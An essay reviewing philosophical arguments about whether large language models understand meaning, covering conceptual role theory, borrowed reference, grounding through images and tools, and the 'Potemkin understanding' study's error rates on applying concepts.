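Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that a word gets its meaning from *reference*, its link to things in the world. "Justice" is meaningful even though there is no object to point to. People also understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion" at once, though nobody has ever seen one.

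Even "postage stamp" is difficult to explain by reference. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make from pheromones. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to *conceptual role* theory, a concept's meaning consists mainly of such relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards came to count as payment, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them.

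Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these relations because people who had the concepts wrote the text. Similarly, a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. On this view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but doesn't know, for example, what a coconut looks like. People who didn't know that water was H<sub>2</sub>O also lacked part of the concept of water, but the word still meant something to them. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models' concepts match human ones, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

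Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a pattern of relations never determines what the pattern is about. For example, someone who means *and* by the word "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of them from "A and B". An AND gate, an electrical circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, has the same structure, but nobody thinks it means anything. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world, such as a link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat".

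The AND gate is a very small structure, and a network of relations among thousands of concepts would fit far fewer things. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a larger example against a related proposal. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, so no one could tell from the weights which language its words belonged to.

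Such a community is hard to imagine in detail. Word patterns depend partly on facts such as which country lies south of Rwanda, so the words of the other language would have to stand for things related to each other in the same way. If the example is possible, it shows that there is more to meaning than relations. Relations could still be part of meaning, which is all Piantadosi and Hill need to claim.

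### Meaning borrowed from other speakers

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that a speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence that falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

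Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has no substantive true beliefs about him. Unlike the ants, he can still refer to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view *externalism* because it bases reference on facts outside the speaker's head. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm."

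A model's training text comes from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its words are therefore forms with a history of use, not bare forms. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write messages as other people do, most of us would say that his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

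They present this as an answer to one argument against models, not as a proof that models' words refer. Luke belongs to the community of English speakers, but it is unclear whether a model does. He may also need a minimal, unspoken intention to use the name as others do, and they leave open whether models can have one. They ask only whether the words refer, not whether the model itself does. Luke can refer to Peano while hardly understanding who he was, so borrowed reference is much less than most people mean by understanding.

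Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but insist that the intention is necessary. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle ambiguities. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she has in mind. They argue that a model has neither in mind, because it represents "bat" by the same vector in both cases and stores only facts about tokens. In their view, readers supply the meaning of its output, as they would for the ants' sentence.

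This is the weakest part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. A transformer looks up the same vector for a given token at the input, but its later layers change that vector according to the surrounding words. Van Dijk and colleagues cite research showing that the resulting representations depend on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set a fairly low standard for the intentions they require. A speaker has an intention if an internal state that represents something leads to her words, even if she could never describe that state. Anthropic's researchers found a state representing Texas in Claude and could change its answer by swapping that state for another, so the state seems to meet this standard.

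They could reply that the state represents only the word "Texas" and its relations to other words. The disagreement is then about what would make an internal state represent a place and not just its name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ellie Pavlick's position that researchers should settle this by studying models' representations, not through thought experiments alone. Such studies can show whether a model has the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, but not whether that structure is enough, because the two sides disagree about that even when they agree on the structure.

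### Images and tools

Current models are often trained on images as well as text, and many of them act through tools, for instance by running programs or searching the web. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict text, so these models don't contradict it. They say a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. A large collection of photos would be enough only if something connected the photos to the words, as captions do. The octopus is therefore a poor model of a system that has learned from captioned pictures.

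Tools supply some of what was missing from the Java example. A model that runs a program and receives the result has access to what the program does, and developers can reward the model when the result is correct. This connects the code to something other than code, but it doesn't put the model in contact with coconuts or bears.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think images help a model understand. Software converts pictures into numbers before the network processes them, as it does with text, and in their view nothing in the network shows whether the numbers came from sentences, proteins or the brain of a fish. But the same argument would imply that people can't see, because signals from the eye and the ear also reach the brain as similar electrical pulses. Signals from a camera vary with the things they come from, which is what matters.

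The more serious limitation is that a captioned photo records someone else's contact with the world. Bender and Koller cite evidence that young children learn words by attending to the same thing as another person, and that Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German from it. If meaning requires this kind of shared attention, looking at pictures is not enough. A model that talks with users about a shared picture or a piece of code comes closer.

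### When a model defines a concept and misapplies it

Many critics rely on models' mistakes rather than on a theory of meaning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the *robustness strategy* in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the teacher will suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, a critic can argue that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds on some questions but fails on slightly altered versions of them.

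*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) applies this strategy systematically. The paper points out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Anyone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a teacher can ask for the definition and skip most of the other questions. If a model can define a haiku but not recognise one, we learn much less about it from the same exam. The paper calls this mismatch *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme.

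The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. These are their error rates on concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
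| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper doubles the error rates for the first task, so that guessing would score 1, and reports an average of 0.55. The rate is less dramatic without the doubling, but a model that can define a concept and still misjudges more than a quarter of the examples has a poor grasp of it. When models also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the entry test, their later performance improved only modestly.

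Mancoridis and colleagues also tested models for inconsistency. They asked each model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, where guessing would give 50%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason in steps, the figure was 2% or less. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept, but this fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet far better than the other two. DeepSeek-R1 still made mistakes in 52% of its edits, so those mistakes apparently have a cause other than inconsistency.

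The main weakness of the study is that it doesn't measure how often people make the same mistakes as the models. The researchers give examples of errors they think no one who understood the concept would make, and some of these examples are convincing. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would struggle to write one. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, experts judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that disagrees with the experts about such a post may still understand the bias. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

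Grzankowski and colleagues doubt more broadly that failures show a model lacks an ability, since something else may prevent the model from using it. They suggest, for example, that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive tokens instead of letters. This probably isn't the full explanation, since GPT-4 could spell nearly all the single-token words that McCoy and colleagues gave it.

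People also fail in odd ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even in a version where the mother had died. If the Moses mistake doesn't show that people can't reason, the surgeon mistake is weak evidence that models can't.

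This is a good reason not to conclude much from a single riddle. It is less persuasive against a failure rate of 40% across many concepts. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability. They add that critics have to decide how closely a model's errors must resemble a person's before the model counts as having the ability, and that critics can't settle this by experiment.

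### Explaining behaviour by its origin

Grzankowski and colleagues call the other strategy they examine the *etiological strategy*. Its proponents explain a model's behaviour by how it came about, and conclude that there is no need to mention beliefs or understanding.

One reductionist argument is that mental explanations are superfluous because token prediction already explains the model's correct answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one about tokens is better. Often they don't compete, for the reasons behind the redescription fallacy. For example, a system may predict what comes after "2 + 2 =" by doing arithmetic. They add that "it predicts tokens" is consistent with every possible output, so it doesn't help predict which one the model will produce, while "it can reason about other people's beliefs" implies that the model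 will pass further tests of that ability.

They overstate this last point, since McCoy and colleagues correctly forecast GPT-4's errors on ciphers from its training objective.

The other version of the objection is that models lack the history that understanding requires. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al.) argued that their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model could still learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it on people's preferences. They also say that critics have to show that understanding requires the missing history, and that current cognitive science can rarely show this.

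They defend *modest inflationism*, the view that we can provisionally credit models with beliefs, desires and knowledge in an undemanding sense, but they do not conclude that models have minds like ours. A belief in this sense is an internal state that represents something and affects behaviour in the way beliefs usually do. One reason they give is that people readily talk about models in these terms. This is weak evidence, because people also grew attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even when they knew it was a program. The evidence from inside networks supports their view better. Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells such models, though their argument doesn't depend on unpublished results.

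They treat consciousness, the capacity to feel pain or joy, as a separate and much more demanding question. The etiological strategy works better here. Training text contains many descriptions of people's experiences, which plausibly explains why a model would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Tests of concept combination don't address consciousness. Working out that a peeled apple is white requires no particular experience, and a model could have the concept in every sense discussed here without being conscious.

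### What successful combination is evidence of

Suppose a model passed all five tests of concept combination for "peeled apple". How much this would count against the meaning claim depends on the theory of meaning:

| What meaning requires | What passing the tests would show |
|---|---|
| The right relations among concepts | Direct evidence that the model has part of the meaning |
| Words with a history of use in a community | Very little, since the words would refer even if the model combined them badly |
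| An intention to communicate something | Some evidence, if an internal state for the combination produces the answer |
| Contact with things through perception or action | Little or nothing, if the test uses only words |

If meaning lies in conceptual relations, combining concepts is close to the best possible evidence of understanding. Knowing that a peeled apple is white, doesn't need washing and will soon turn brown is a large part of knowing what "peeled apple" means. On the same theory, Potemkin failures count directly against a model, because a model that can define a concept but can't apply it lacks some of those relations. On the theory of borrowed reference, neither result matters much, because a speaker can refer to someone while being wrong about them, as Luke did with Peano.

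van Dijk and colleagues take a different approach, which they call pragmatic. Nobody can observe another person's understanding, so we attribute it to people because doing so helps us predict what they will do. On this view, a model's success with new phrases gives us a reason to say that it understands them, as long as this leads us to expect the right behaviour elsewhere. Potemkin failures show how that expectation can go wrong.

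If meaning depends on intentions, combining concepts perfectly may not be enough for understanding. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." Combining "China" and "trip" gives a journey, but the speaker means a person who has recently been to China and will talk about nothing else. To understand the sentence, a listener has to work out what the speaker means by it. Correctly interpreting many new phrases of this kind would be better evidence that a model grasps intentions than knowing the colour of a peeled apple, though Bender and Koller would still want to know whether the model had learned this from more than text.

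Someone who thinks meaning requires grounding would need a different test. Researchers could give a robot several pieces of fruit and a peeler and ask it for a peeled apple, having made sure that its training included no pictures of peeled apples. To succeed, the robot would have to connect the combined concept to an object in front of it, which the octopus could not do with a coconut.
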